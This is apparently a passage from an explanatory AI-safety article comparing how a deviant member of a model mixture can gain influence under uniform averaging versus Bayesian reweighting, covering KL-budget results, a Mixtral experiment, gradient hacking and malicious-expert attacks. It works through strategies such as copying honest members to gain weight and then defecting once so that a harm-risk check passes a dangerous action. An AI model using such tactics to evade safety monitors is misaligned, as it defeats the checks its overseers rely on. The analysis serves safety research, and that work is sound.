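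Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation distance, and found it worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are the ones that maximize expected utility, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. A deviant member of a uniform average is in a similar position, because it can put its entire 0.05 share of the probability on the action that best serves its goal. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives probability zero.

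The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the budget; training might not find it. The ideal mixture is also impossible to compute, and K(vξ) is hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues suggest choosing v so that the product is simple, which may reduce utility, but they don't say how large the term would be in practice. If it ran to thousands of bits, the bound would permit little.

### The Mixtral experiment

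To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. The student's lines were written by Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model they described as nearly state of the art at the time. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy, so the budget limited how far the teacher could depart from what Mixtral would have written.

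The usual fixed penalty per token did not work for Cohen and colleagues. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and if they raised it, the agent never learned anything. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the general explanation that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and a KL penalty only pushes back against it. Cohen and colleagues instead built an agent that could not exceed a fixed total for the conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

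The trained teachers mostly stopped talking. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into 256 tokens. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat limit was too tight for that change, and the agents under it fell silent less reliably.

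A budget of 10 nats is enough to select something with a weight of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent had moved further from real human conversation than from Mixtral's model of it. This is a plausible guess about training data they had not seen.

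Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total divergence budget the same. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. If divergence per token determined how the agents behaved, they should have behaved more normally. The result is consistent with switching behavior using divergence once rather than at every token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence.

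GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts in pairs and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

They conclude that the result "is not catastrophic, but it is bad." They also say that it doesn't confirm the theorem directly, because both Mixtral and the training were too weak. In particular, the theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment covers one model and one rather odd reward, and Mixtral is not explicitly a Bayesian mixture. Still, it shows an optimizer departing from the base model once to start a simple pattern that the base model then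 continues, which is the part of the argument that carries over to a mixture with a deviant member.

### Later work on the same weakness

The paper, published in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference in July 2025, proposes replacing the base policy with an imitator that Cohen and colleagues had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported member gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help. If the true human policy is among those members, an agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the human. Nobody has tested this on a language model, because it is not yet clear how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation.

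*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the members that predict that the future will differ from the past. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its mixture allows for rewards as low as −L. Whenever something simple and new happens, some members predict a reward of −L from then on, and past data can't rule them out. If those members hold a share q of the weight, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A trusted mentor takes over when the agent's estimate falls to −1 or below, so with L = 999, a share of 0.002 is enough to hand over control.

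Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L that this guarantee requires, and their limit on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also treats harmless novelty as dangerous, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't. The result is theoretical so far and applies to an agent that no computer could run exactly. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

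### What keeps the shift harmless

An operator can allow for a deviant member by setting the cutoff below the intended threshold. If the system lets an action through only when the mixture is at or below 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, the other nineteen members must average 0.01 or less, whatever the deviant member reports. Allowing for three deviant members lowers the cutoff to 0.0085. A lower cutoff also blocks some actions that every member rates as acceptable.

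Margins do not reduce the risk from repeated draws, which can be lowered only by using a smaller weight or fewer draws. At a weight of 0.05, the chance of at least one deviant output in two draws is nearly 10%.

Optimization is the hardest to rule out, because a divergence of only 0.14 nats can raise the deviant member's share of the output from 5% to 20%. Users can optimize as well as training algorithms. A user who regenerates an answer until one appeals to them is selecting among draws, and after ten attempts the chance that the deviant member wrote at least one of the candidates is 0.40. The cap gives the most protection when a person reads a forecast once, as a probability, and no decision depends on its second decimal place.

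## How does a member gain weight under Bayesian reweighting?

Under Bayesian reweighting, a member's weight depends on how its log loss compares with the other members'. In the running example, the deviant member can raise its weight from 0.05 to nearly 1 by predicting slightly better than the other nineteen, or to about one half by copying the best of them.

### The odds form

Write Lᵢ for member i's total log loss on the data D. Since pᵢ(D) is e^(−Lᵢ), the earlier formula for the ratio of two members' weights becomes

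wᵢ(D) / wⱼ(D) = (wᵢ / wⱼ) × e^(Lⱼ − Lᵢ)

Each nat by which member i leads member j multiplies the ratio by about 2.72.

Suppose the deviant member predicts 0.001 nats better per observation than each of the other nineteen. Its starting odds against them are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. After 10,000 observations it leads by 10 nats. Since e^10 is about 22,026, its odds are then about 22,026 to 19 and its weight is about 0.999. Its weight passes one half after about 2,944 observations, when its lead reaches ln 19.

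An advantage of 0.001 nats is too small to notice in a single prediction. If the others give the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, the deviant member needs to give it only 0.5005. But each observation with this advantage multiplies the member's odds by about 1.001, so 10,000 observations multiply them by about 22,000. A smaller starting weight only delays the rise. With the same advantage, a member that starts with a weight of one in a million reaches one half after about 13,800 observations, which is one reason small weights matter in the malign prior argument.

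A more accurate member's lead fluctuates by chance. Suppose a coin is fair, the deviant member gives heads 0.5, and the other nineteen give it 0.522. Their log loss is about 0.001 nats per toss higher on average, but a run of heads favors them. After 10,000 tosses, the deviant member's lead has a mean of about 10 nats and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so there is still a 6% chance that its weight is below one half. After 40,000 tosses, that chance is below 0.01%. The mean lead grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root, so even a tiny advantage outweighs the fluctuations over a long enough record.

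One surprising event can shift the weights as much as thousands of ordinary ones. For example, a single unlikely word raised the deviant member's weight from 0.05 to 0.98. A member with advance information about such an event, or the ability to cause it, could gain that much weight without any other advantage.

A true member has the lowest expected log loss, so the deviant member can be expected to gain weight relative to every other member only if none of the others is a true member.

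### Copying the best member

A deviant member can also gain weight without predicting better than every honest member. Suppose that from the first round it copies the honest member that turns out to be the best. If the two of them lead each of the other eighteen by G nats, the deviant member's weight is

e^G / (2e^G + 18)

The table compares this with the case in which the deviant member leads all nineteen by the same amount.

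| Lead in nats | Deviant member's weight if it leads all nineteen | Deviant member's weight if it copies the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

A deviant member that copies the best honest member never gains weight relative to it. Both gain weight because the other eighteen members lose it, and the two together approach a weight of 1, split equally. If three deviant members all copied the best honest member, the three would approach a combined weight of three quarters. If a single deviant member copied a member that started with twice its weight, it would approach only one third.

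However, the deviant member can reach one half only if it starts copying the best member before falling behind it, which takes luck or prior information, such as the members' results on earlier tests. If it is already 2 nats behind when it starts copying, it stays 2 nats behind, and its weight never exceeds 0.12. If there is no information about which member will do best, it can hedge by predicting each round with the Bayesian mixture of the other nineteen. Its probability for the whole record then equals the average of theirs, and its weight stays at exactly 0.05.

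### Conditional questions reweight the members

An operator who never updates any weights can still end up with Bayesian reweighting by asking a conditional question. Suppose each member gives a *joint distribution*, which covers several events and their combinations, and the operator averages these with fixed weights. The average's probability of Y given a condition C is its probability of both together, divided by its probability of C:

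p(Y | C) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(C) pᵢ(Y | C) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(C)

Each member's answer to the conditional question now has a weight proportional to wᵢpᵢ(C), which is Bayes' rule with C as the data.

For example, an operator asks how likely a dam is to fail if a particular valve jams. Nineteen members give the jam a probability of 0.001 and say that failure would then be 90% likely. The deviant member gives the jam 0.5 and says that the dam would certainly hold. Its weight in the answer is

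(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.96

and the mixture puts the risk of failure after a jam at about 0.03. Had the operator asked every member the conditional question directly and averaged the answers, the result would have been 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

The cap on joint probabilities still holds. The deviant member has raised the mixture's probability of a jam from 0.001 to about 0.026, a change well within its limit of 0.05. But the conditional probability is a ratio of two small numbers, and a change within the cap can multiply a small number many times. To get half the weight, the deviant member only needs to give the condition a probability of 0.019, nineteen times the others' average. It can gain much less weight when the condition is common. If the others give C a probability of 0.5, the deviant member's weight rises only to 0.095 even if it gives C a probability of 1.

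The deviant member didn't need a good record to gain this weight. The valve may never jam, so nothing may ever show that 0.5 was too high. An operator can avoid the problem by averaging the members' conditional answers, or at least detect it by checking how much the members disagree about the condition.

### Averages over whole sequences

The same formula shows why averaging over whole sequences agrees with Bayesian reweighting, a result of Veness and colleagues. If C is everything observed so far and Y is the next observation, the fraction wᵢpᵢ(C) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(C) is member i's posterior weight.

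Suppose an operator averages the probabilities that twenty members assign to whole records of 10,001 rounds, and gives each member a permanent share of 1/20. If the deviant member has predicted the first 10,000 rounds better than each of the others by 0.001 nats per round, its weight in the forecast for the last round is 0.999. The operator could still believe that no member can gain influence, because the shares in the average never change.

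This doesn't contradict the cap of 0.05 on the probability of any set of whole sequences. The deviant member's expected weight, calculated with the mixture's own probabilities, is still 0.05 after any number of rounds, so the records that would raise it to 0.999 have a combined probability of at most about 0.05 under the mixture. But the actual record comes from the world and may well be one of them.

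When a mixture assigns probabilities to whole texts, it conditions on the user's prompt as well as on the text it has generated. An odd phrase in the prompt can therefore raise the deviant member's weight, just as an unlikely word in the generated text can.

### Why model averaging settles on one member

Statisticians call the Bayesian rule *Bayesian model averaging* when the members are models fitted to data. In theory it is the optimal way to combine them. Domingos (2000, *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*) compared it with simpler methods, such as bagging, on sets of learned rules. Bagging trains one algorithm on many random resamples of the data and combines the results. Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates than the simpler methods, which Domingos attributed to a marked tendency to overfit.

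Minka (2002) replied in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that this was to be expected. Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and the weights express uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, that uncertainty shrinks and the weight moves to a single hypothesis. Minka calls this "soft model selection". Hutter also assumes that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and that one of them is the true distribution.

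In Minka's example, three circles overlap, and a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a hypothesis that classifies the points inside it as "o", so an equal vote of the three is always right. Bayesian averaging instead shifts its weight to the topmost circle, which fits slightly better than the other two, and becomes less accurate as the training set grows. Minka adds that the difference between error rates of 20% and 19.99% is enough for the better hypothesis to end up with all the weight.

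With a gap that small, chance determines the weights long before accuracy does. Suppose two members are each right 80% of the time, make errors independently, and assign probability 0.8 to whichever answer they favor. They disagree on about 32% of cases, and each disagreement moves the log odds between them up or down by 1.39 nats. After 1,000 cases, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 25 nats, and there is roughly an 85% chance that one of the two has more than 99% of the weight. A deviant member no better than its rivals could gain or lose nearly all the weight this way.

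Minka's remedy keeps Bayes' rule but makes each hypothesis a weighted combination of the original models. In the circles example, this converges to the equal vote. A related method, *Bayesian stacking*, chooses the combination with the best log score. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) shows that the online version, which updates after every observation, is equivalent to a well-studied investment problem. In that analogy, uniform averaging means restoring equal holdings every day. Bayesian model averaging means buying equal amounts once and never rebalancing, so the best performer eventually makes up almost the whole portfolio. Online stacking looks for the best fixed proportions to restore each day, and it significantly outperformed online Bayesian averaging in all of the paper's tests.

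### Why neural network ensembles usually keep equal weights

People who build ensembles of neural networks mostly don't address how to weight them. The usual method is the deep ensemble, which *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes as still a gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses deep ensembles with equal weights to forecast the El Niño climate cycle and finds that they outperform single models. Mattei puts Bayesian model averaging in a different category of ensemble.

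Equal weights work well here partly because the networks differ only in their random starting points, so none is likely to be much better than the rest. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested whether unequal weights would help by fitting stacking weights to ensembles of Bayesian neural networks on two standard image datasets. On a scale where 1 means exactly equal, the evenness of the fitted weights was 0.99997 and 0.99999. In an ensemble of twenty, a value of 0.99997 would mean that a typical weight differs from 0.05 by less than 0.001.

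Bayesian reweighting could still have put nearly all the weight on one of the same networks. If one network were better than the others by 0.001 nats per image, its total log-likelihood would be 10 nats higher after 10,000 images. Stacking would give that network little extra weight, because the average of all the networks predicts better than any one of them.

Some researchers nonetheless describe deep ensembles as Bayesian. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that equal weighting implies that every trained network has the same posterior probability, and warns that the real probabilities may differ a lot. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* avoids this problem by learning the prior from the same data. Under its approach, the prior already matches the posterior, so no reweighting is needed. An operator therefore can't infer from the word "Bayesian"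 how far a deviant member can move such an ensemble, and would need to check how the software sets the weights.

### Can a member influence a weight set by gradient descent?

Developers can also train the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient hacking* is the hypothesized case in which a model manipulates this process to serve its own goal.

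*A toy model of gradient hacking*, an online forum post, considers a mixture of a good model with zero loss and a deviant one that has access to its own weight, v. The post assumes that the mixture's loss is the weighted average of the members' losses, and that training changes only the weights. The deviant member performs badly at low weight and better as its weight rises. In one version, its loss is 0.11/v − 0.1, so the mixture's loss is 0.11 − 0.1v.

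| Deviant member's weight | Its own loss | Mixture's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.085 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Every increase in v lowers the mixture's loss, so gradient descent gives the deviant member all the weight, even though the good model alone would have had no loss. Under Bayesian reweighting, the same behavior would greatly reduce the member's odds, since a loss of 2.1 nats in one round divides them by about eight.

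The discussion below the post revealed a serious problem with the assumption about losses. Suppose the data lie on the line Y = X + 1, and two models predict Y = X and Y = X + 2. Each model has a total squared error of 3 on three data points, but the equally weighted average of their predictions has zero error. The post's author conceded that the toy model didn't apply to this task and could not find a concrete task where it did, but conjectured that it might hold approximately for parts of large networks. With log loss, a member with a weight of 0.05 can add at most 0.051 nats to the mixture's loss, which is less than the 0.105 in the table. Its predictions could still make the loss fall as its weight rises from there.

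Whether the trick works also depends on how training computes the slope of the loss. At v = 0.05, giving the deviant member more weight directly raises the loss by 2.1 per unit of weight, because its predictions are worse. The improvement it makes in response lowers the loss by 2.2 per unit, for a net slope of −0.1. Gradient descent counts that improvement only if the weight affects the member's output through the network's own calculations. The post suggests that information about the weights might leak in through the data, but standard training treats the data as constant, so the slope would be +2.1 and the deviant member would lose weight. A commenter suggests that a recurrent network, which feeds its own results back into later steps, might learn to estimate some combination of its own weights, which could preserve the effect.

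*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* argues that a model can't protect its goal with the cruder strategy of performing terribly if training changes that goal at all. Gradient descent responds only to the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and if a tiny change in one direction raises the loss, a tiny change in the opposite direction lowers it. A collapse in performance that happens only after a larger change doesn't affect that slope. The toy model avoids this problem because its member improves smoothly as the member's weight rises.

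In a real network, training would also change the deviant member itself. The mixture's loss falls when that member stops performing badly on purpose, so gradient descent tends to remove the behavior the trick relies on. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* reports this problem in trying to keep such a component stable. It also points out that with fixed training data, the loss for every parameter setting is fixed before training begins, so a would-be gradient hacker has to be at a local minimum of that loss or exploit a flaw in the optimizer. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports failing to build toy examples by hand after a reasonable amount of time, but allows that this may only reflect a lack of creativity.

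An operator combining finished models can rule out the trick by recording all their predictions before fitting the weights, since the predictions then can't depend on the weights. This doesn't help if the mixture's outputs affect the data it later learns from, as they do in reinforcement learning. A deviant member could then steer events towards situations where it predicts better than the others, and so gain weight under Bayesian reweighting as well.

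## Which rule limits a deviant member better?

Neither rule is better in every case, because they cap different things. Uniform averaging caps how far the deviant member can move each prediction, but the member can move the prediction that far in every round. Bayesian reweighting caps the net log loss the member can add over the whole record, so a member that has lowered the mixture's loss for a long time can then raise it sharply in a single round.

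### A cap on each prediction and a cap on the total

The Bayesian mixture in the running example has two parts: the deviant member, with a starting weight of 0.05, and the Bayesian mixture of the nineteen honest members, with 0.95. Let d(D) and h(D) be the probabilities that these two parts give to the whole record D. The full mixture gives D the probability

M(D) = 0.95 h(D) + 0.05 d(D) ≥ 0.95 h(D)

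Hutter calls this inequality dominance and treats it as the mixture's most important property. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the honest mixture's by at most ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats, regardless of the record's length. With three deviant members, the limit is ln(1/0.85), or 0.163 nats.

As shown earlier, the deviant member can add up to 0.051 nats of loss per round under uniform averaging, compared with the honest members' average. Over 1,000 rounds the added loss can reach 51 nats, in which case the full average gives the record about 2 × 10²² times less probability than the honest average does.

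To do that much damage, the deviant member has to give the actual outcome probability zero every time, which requires advance knowledge of the outcomes. Suppose instead that the event is a fair coin toss, the honest members all give heads a probability of 0.5, and the deviant member gives it 0 or 1 at random. Under uniform averaging, the deviant member then adds an average of about 0.00125 nats per toss to the mixture's loss, or 1.25 nats in 1,000 tosses. Under Bayesian reweighting, it would lose all its weight at its first wrong prediction.

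The two caps also use different baselines. Each limits the damage from the deviant member relative to the honest members' mixture under the same rule, but neither measures how good that mixture is. Suppose that one honest member gives every actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other eighteen give it 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, the honest members' uniform average loses 652 nats, while their Bayesian mixture loses at most 108. But in Minka's three-circles example, an equal vote did better than Bayesian averaging.

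### Saved log loss can pay for one large error

Let w be the deviant member's current weight. The honest part then holds 1 − w, which equals 0.95 h(D)/M(D). Rearranging gives the log loss that the mixture has saved so far, compared with the honest mixture alone:

saved so far = ln(0.95 / (1 − w))

In the next round, the deviant member, with weight w, does the most damage by assigning zero probability to the outcome that occurs. This adds ln(1/(1 − w)) nats to the mixture's loss, which is always 0.051 nats more than the member's earlier predictions have reduced it.

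| Deviant member's weight | Nats saved so far | Most it can add in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.642 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 2.251 | 2.303 |
| 0.999 | 6.856 | 6.908 |

The deviant member from the previous section, which predicted 0.001 nats better per round than each of the others, had a weight of about 0.999 after 10,000 rounds. Suppose the next question is whether an action will cause serious harm, and the system blocks any action with a risk above 0.01. The honest members put the risk at 0.5 and the deviant member puts it at zero. The Bayesian mixture gives a risk of about 0.0004, so the system allows the action. With a uniform average, the risk would have been 0.475 and the system would have blocked it.

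If the harm occurs, the mixture loses about 7.06 nats more than the honest members on that prediction. Over the previous 10,000 predictions it had lost about 7.01 nats less than they did, so its total is 0.051 nats worse than theirs. The cumulative cap held exactly but did nothing to prevent the harm. Log loss counts every prediction equally, so lower losses on thousands of trivial questions can offset an error on the one that matters.

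The deviant member doesn't have to lose all its weight. If it reports 0.009 instead of zero, the mixture gives about 0.0094 and the action still goes ahead. After the harm, the member keeps a weight of about 0.95. It loses 4.0 nats relative to the honest members, which it can regain in about 4,000 rounds at 0.001 nats per round. It could therefore get one such action through every 4,000 rounds for as long as its advantage lasted.

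A deviant member has less power if it copies the best honest member. With a weight of one half, it can still raise an event's probability from 0.001 to about 0.5, which is enough to block almost any action. But it can at most halve a probability, so it can't lower a risk of 0.5 below the threshold of 0.01, which would take a weight of more than 0.98.

### When one member is true

If one of the honest members is a true member, the deviant member can no longer expect to gain on it. Let Z be the deviant member's weight divided by the true member's. When outcome x occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies Z by d(x)/t(x), where d(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that the two members gave it. Since x occurs with probability t(x), the average multiplier is

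Σₓ t(x) × d(x)/t(x) = Σₓ d(x) ≤ 1

where the sums cover the outcomes that can occur. For a fair coin, a deviant member that gives heads 0.9 multiplies Z by 1.8 if the coin lands heads and by 0.2 if it lands tails, for an average of exactly 1. No strategy makes Z rise in expectation.

*Ville's inequality* turns this into a limit that holds for all time. If a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, whatever has happened so far, the probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. For example, suppose a gambler starts with $1, plays fair games, cannot borrow, and stops if she reaches $19. Her expected holdings never exceed $1, so her probability of reaching $19 is at most 1/19.

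The deviant member and the true member start with equal weights, so the chance that the deviant member's weight ever reaches 19 times the true member's is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. The same limit applies to the deviant member's weight ever reaching 0.95, which requires a ratio of at least 19. For a weight of 0.999, the limit is about 0.1%. If three members deviate, their combined weight starts at three times the true member's, so the chance that it ever reaches 19 times the true member's is at most 3/19.

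The deviant member can reach the limit of 1/19 by copying the true member until some event has a probability of exactly 1/19, and then giving that event a probability of 1. If the event happens, the ratio jumps to 19, and otherwise the deviant member's weight falls to 0. If the deviant member only ever copies, the ratio stays at 1 and its weight can still approach one half. Ville's inequality allows this, since for c = 1 it gives only a probability of at most 1.

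*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) proves a result of the same form. The imitator considers a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The chance that the true model ever fails this test is at most α divided by its prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.05 and α = 0.001, the chance is at most 2%.

These limits require the outcomes to follow the true member's probabilities even given all the information the deviant member has. A deviant member that receives the result of each fair coin toss before predicting it can double Z every time. The member that assigns probability 0.5 to heads then fails this requirement, even if it looks well calibrated.

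### Hutter's bound on total error

A true member also limits the total distance between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities. The expected KL divergences of successive predictions sum to the KL divergence of the whole record. Dominance, applied to the true member, caps that sum at ln(1/w), where w is now the true member's prior weight. Hutter uses this to show that the total expected *squared Hellinger distance* is also at most ln(1/w), which is ln 20, or 3.0, in the running example. The squared Hellinger distance between two predictions is the sum over outcomes of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities.

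The same argument bounds squared error. For a yes-or-no event, the squared error in the Bayesian mixture's probability is at most half the KL divergence, so the expected total over all rounds is at most about 1.5. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of rounds with an error of at least 0.1 is at most 150, however long the mixture runs. For errors of at least 0.5, the limit is six rounds. A uniform average that is wrong by 0.05 in every round passes a total of 1.5 after about 600 rounds, and its total keeps growing. Even without a deviant member, honest members with poor models would keep the uniform average wrong, because they never lose weight.

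These limits apply to expected totals, but large overruns are unlikely. Hutter shows that the total Hellinger distance exceeds ln(1/w) by c with probability at most e^(−c/2), which is about 0.7% for c = 10.

Hutter also extends the result to decisions whose losses each lie between 0 and 1. The square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the loss with known probabilities by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 2.45 in the running example. If an operator who knew the true probabilities would lose 100 in total, one who relied on the mixture would lose at most 155. If the first would lose nothing, the second would lose at most 6. These losses are measured in units of the largest loss that any decision can cause, so if one decision could be a disaster and the rest are trivial, a limit of 6 does not exclude the disaster.

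Hutter says such totals "give no guarantee on the next instance." In his example, a mixture over all computable models has been given data in which the sun rises every day. The probability it assigns to the pattern breaking falls quickly on most days, but rises on days whose number has a short description, such as day 2²⁰.

An operator can update the limit by restarting the count with today's weights. If the true member and a copier each have a weight of one half, the expected total of future squared errors is at most half of ln 2, or about 0.35. That allows for one error of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the total, but not two. If the true member's weight has fallen to 0.001, the limit is about 3.5.

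### Without a true member

Cohen and colleagues call the assumption that one member is true *realizability*. They concede that it is infeasible in many contexts, since a computational model of a person will never match that person exactly.

Without it, the mixture's total log loss still exceeds any member's by at most that member's ln(1/w). This includes the best honest member, so the deviant member can't make the mixture's total loss more than 3.0 nats higher than that member's. But this bound no longer keeps the mixture close to the true probabilities. If the best member's divergence from the truth is 0.01 nats in every round, the mixture's total divergence can grow by about 0.01 nats per round, without limit.

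Ville's inequality also no longer limits the deviant member's chance of gaining weight relative to the honest members. In the earlier coin example, the coin was fair, the deviant member gave heads a probability of 0.5, and the honest members gave it 0.522. The expected ratio of the deviant member's weight to each honest member's grows by about 0.19% per toss. The probability that this ratio reaches 19 approaches 1 as the tosses continue.

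The loss of protection is gradual, however. An honest member whose total divergence from the truth is K nats can expect to fall behind the deviant member by at most K nats. Hutter gives cases where such a total grows very slowly. If a mixture covers a family of models with d continuous parameters, and one setting of those parameters matches the truth, the mixture's total divergence grows roughly as (d/2) ln n after n observations. For a coin with an unknown bias, this term is about 6.9 nats after a million tosses. Protection eventually fails if the honest member keeps falling behind at a steady rate, even one as small as 0.001 nats per round.

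### Malicious experts against multiplicative weights

The two-expert model of Etesami and colleagues has an honest expert with accuracy μ and a malicious expert that knows every outcome in advance. The forecaster announces the combined weight of the experts who predict 1, and its loss is the distance between that weight and the outcome.

Multiplying an expert's weight by ε after each mistake is equivalent to Bayesian updating in which the expert assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to the outcome it predicts. Setting ε = 1/9 matches this probability to the honest expert's accuracy when μ = 0.9.

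A malicious expert that always lies adds little to the forecaster's loss when the weights are updated. From equal weights, its weight falls to 0.1 after one disagreement with the honest expert and to about 0.012 after two. The formula Etesami and colleagues derive for this strategy implies that the expert adds at most about 0.61 to the forecaster's total loss, however many rounds there are. If the weights were fixed at one half, it would add 0.45 in every round.

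Etesami and colleagues also prove that no plan fixed in advance does much better than always lying. They take this as evidence that the rule is not very robust, since a naive attacker does almost as well as a sophisticated one. But no plan fixed in advance raises the forecaster's long-run average loss above the honest expert's.

A malicious expert that adapts can do lasting damage. Bayraktar and colleagues analyze a simple strategy that alternates between two weights. With μ = 0.9, ε = 1/9 and equal starting weights, it works as follows:

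1. At a weight of 0.5, the malicious expert lies. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight falls to 0.1.
2. At a weight of 0.1, it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its weight to 0.5.

The forecaster loses 0.55 on average in rounds when the malicious expert lies and 0.09 in the others. In the long run, the malicious expert lies in one round out of ten, which is also the honest expert's error rate. The forecaster's average loss is therefore 0.136 per round instead of 0.10, and this extra loss of 0.036 per round continues indefinitely. Harsher updating increases the loss because the weights swing further. The average is about 0.144 with ε = 0.01 and about 0.102 with ε = 0.9.

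This is consistent with the cumulative cap, which applies to the Bayesian mixture's log loss. When the two experts start with equal weights, the mixture's total log loss is at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) more than the honest expert's. The forecaster in this model announces the weights and is scored by absolute error, and a fixed ε doesn't cap the total extra absolute error.

Bayraktar and colleagues show that the forecaster can fix this by updating more gently over time. In round t, a mistake multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η), where η = √(8 ln 2 / t). The multiplier is about 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in the hundredth and 0.98 in the ten-thousandth. Over N rounds, the forecaster's expected total loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most 2√((N/2) ln 2) + 0.3. For N = 10,000, this limits the forecaster's expected total loss to about 1,118, compared with 1,360 for the alternating strategy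 against a fixed ε of 1/9. For a million rounds, the figures are about 101,178 and 136,000.

The average loss therefore approaches the honest expert's 0.10, which is the best the forecaster can guarantee because the malicious expert can always lie. But this limits only the total loss, so a malicious expert that has told the truth long enough to hold most of the weight can still cause a loss close to 1 in a single round.

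These results depend heavily on the malicious expert's foreknowledge of the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues prove that a malicious expert with no information about the outcomes can do no better than guess at random. They also simulated four honest experts and one malicious one. When the honest experts were equally accurate, replacing them with a single expert with the same accuracy and their combined weight gave nearly the same loss. The losses differed more when the honest experts' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

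*Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) reports small simulations in which an adversary controlled a tenth of the experts and let some of them predict correctly to preserve their weight. With 1,000 experts, the combined weight of the adversary's experts rose for about 11 rounds and then declined. The honest experts guessed at random, so the timing is a poor guide to mixtures of skilled members.

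### The two rules in four cases

Reweighting suits an operator who makes many predictions with similar stakes, because total error matters and a persistently bad member soon loses its influence. Uniform averaging is safer when one wrong prediction could be disastrous and a deviant member might deviate only on that prediction. Reweighting is much safer when the mixture includes a true member, but an operator usually can't confirm that it does. The table gives the limits for one deviant member among twenty.

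| Case | Uniform averaging | Bayesian reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant deviation | Shifts of up to 0.05 in every round; up to 51 nats of extra loss in 1,000 rounds | At most 0.051 nats of extra loss in total, because the member loses its weight |
| Copying the best honest member, then deviating | A shift of up to 0.05 | A weight approaching 0.5, so a shift of up to about 0.5; the weight falls if the outcome goes against it |
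| A real advantage of 0.001 nats per round for 10,000 rounds | A shift of up to 0.05; the average gains little from the better predictions | A weight of about 0.999 and almost complete control of the next prediction |
| A true member present | Shifts of up to 0.05 in every round; the average may never approach the true probabilities | Expected squared error of at most about 1.5 in total; a chance of at most 1/19 that the deviant member's weight ever reaches 0.95, though copying can still bring it close to 0.5 |

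## Could a hypothesis with a tiny prior weight steer a Bayesian mixture?

In principle, a hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a trillion can end up with most of the weight if nearly everything that outweighs it predicts the data badly. Whether malign hypotheses would gain that much weight depends on their weight relative to the accurate hypotheses that fit the same data. Researchers' estimates of this ratio differ by many orders of magnitude.

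### Paul Christiano's argument

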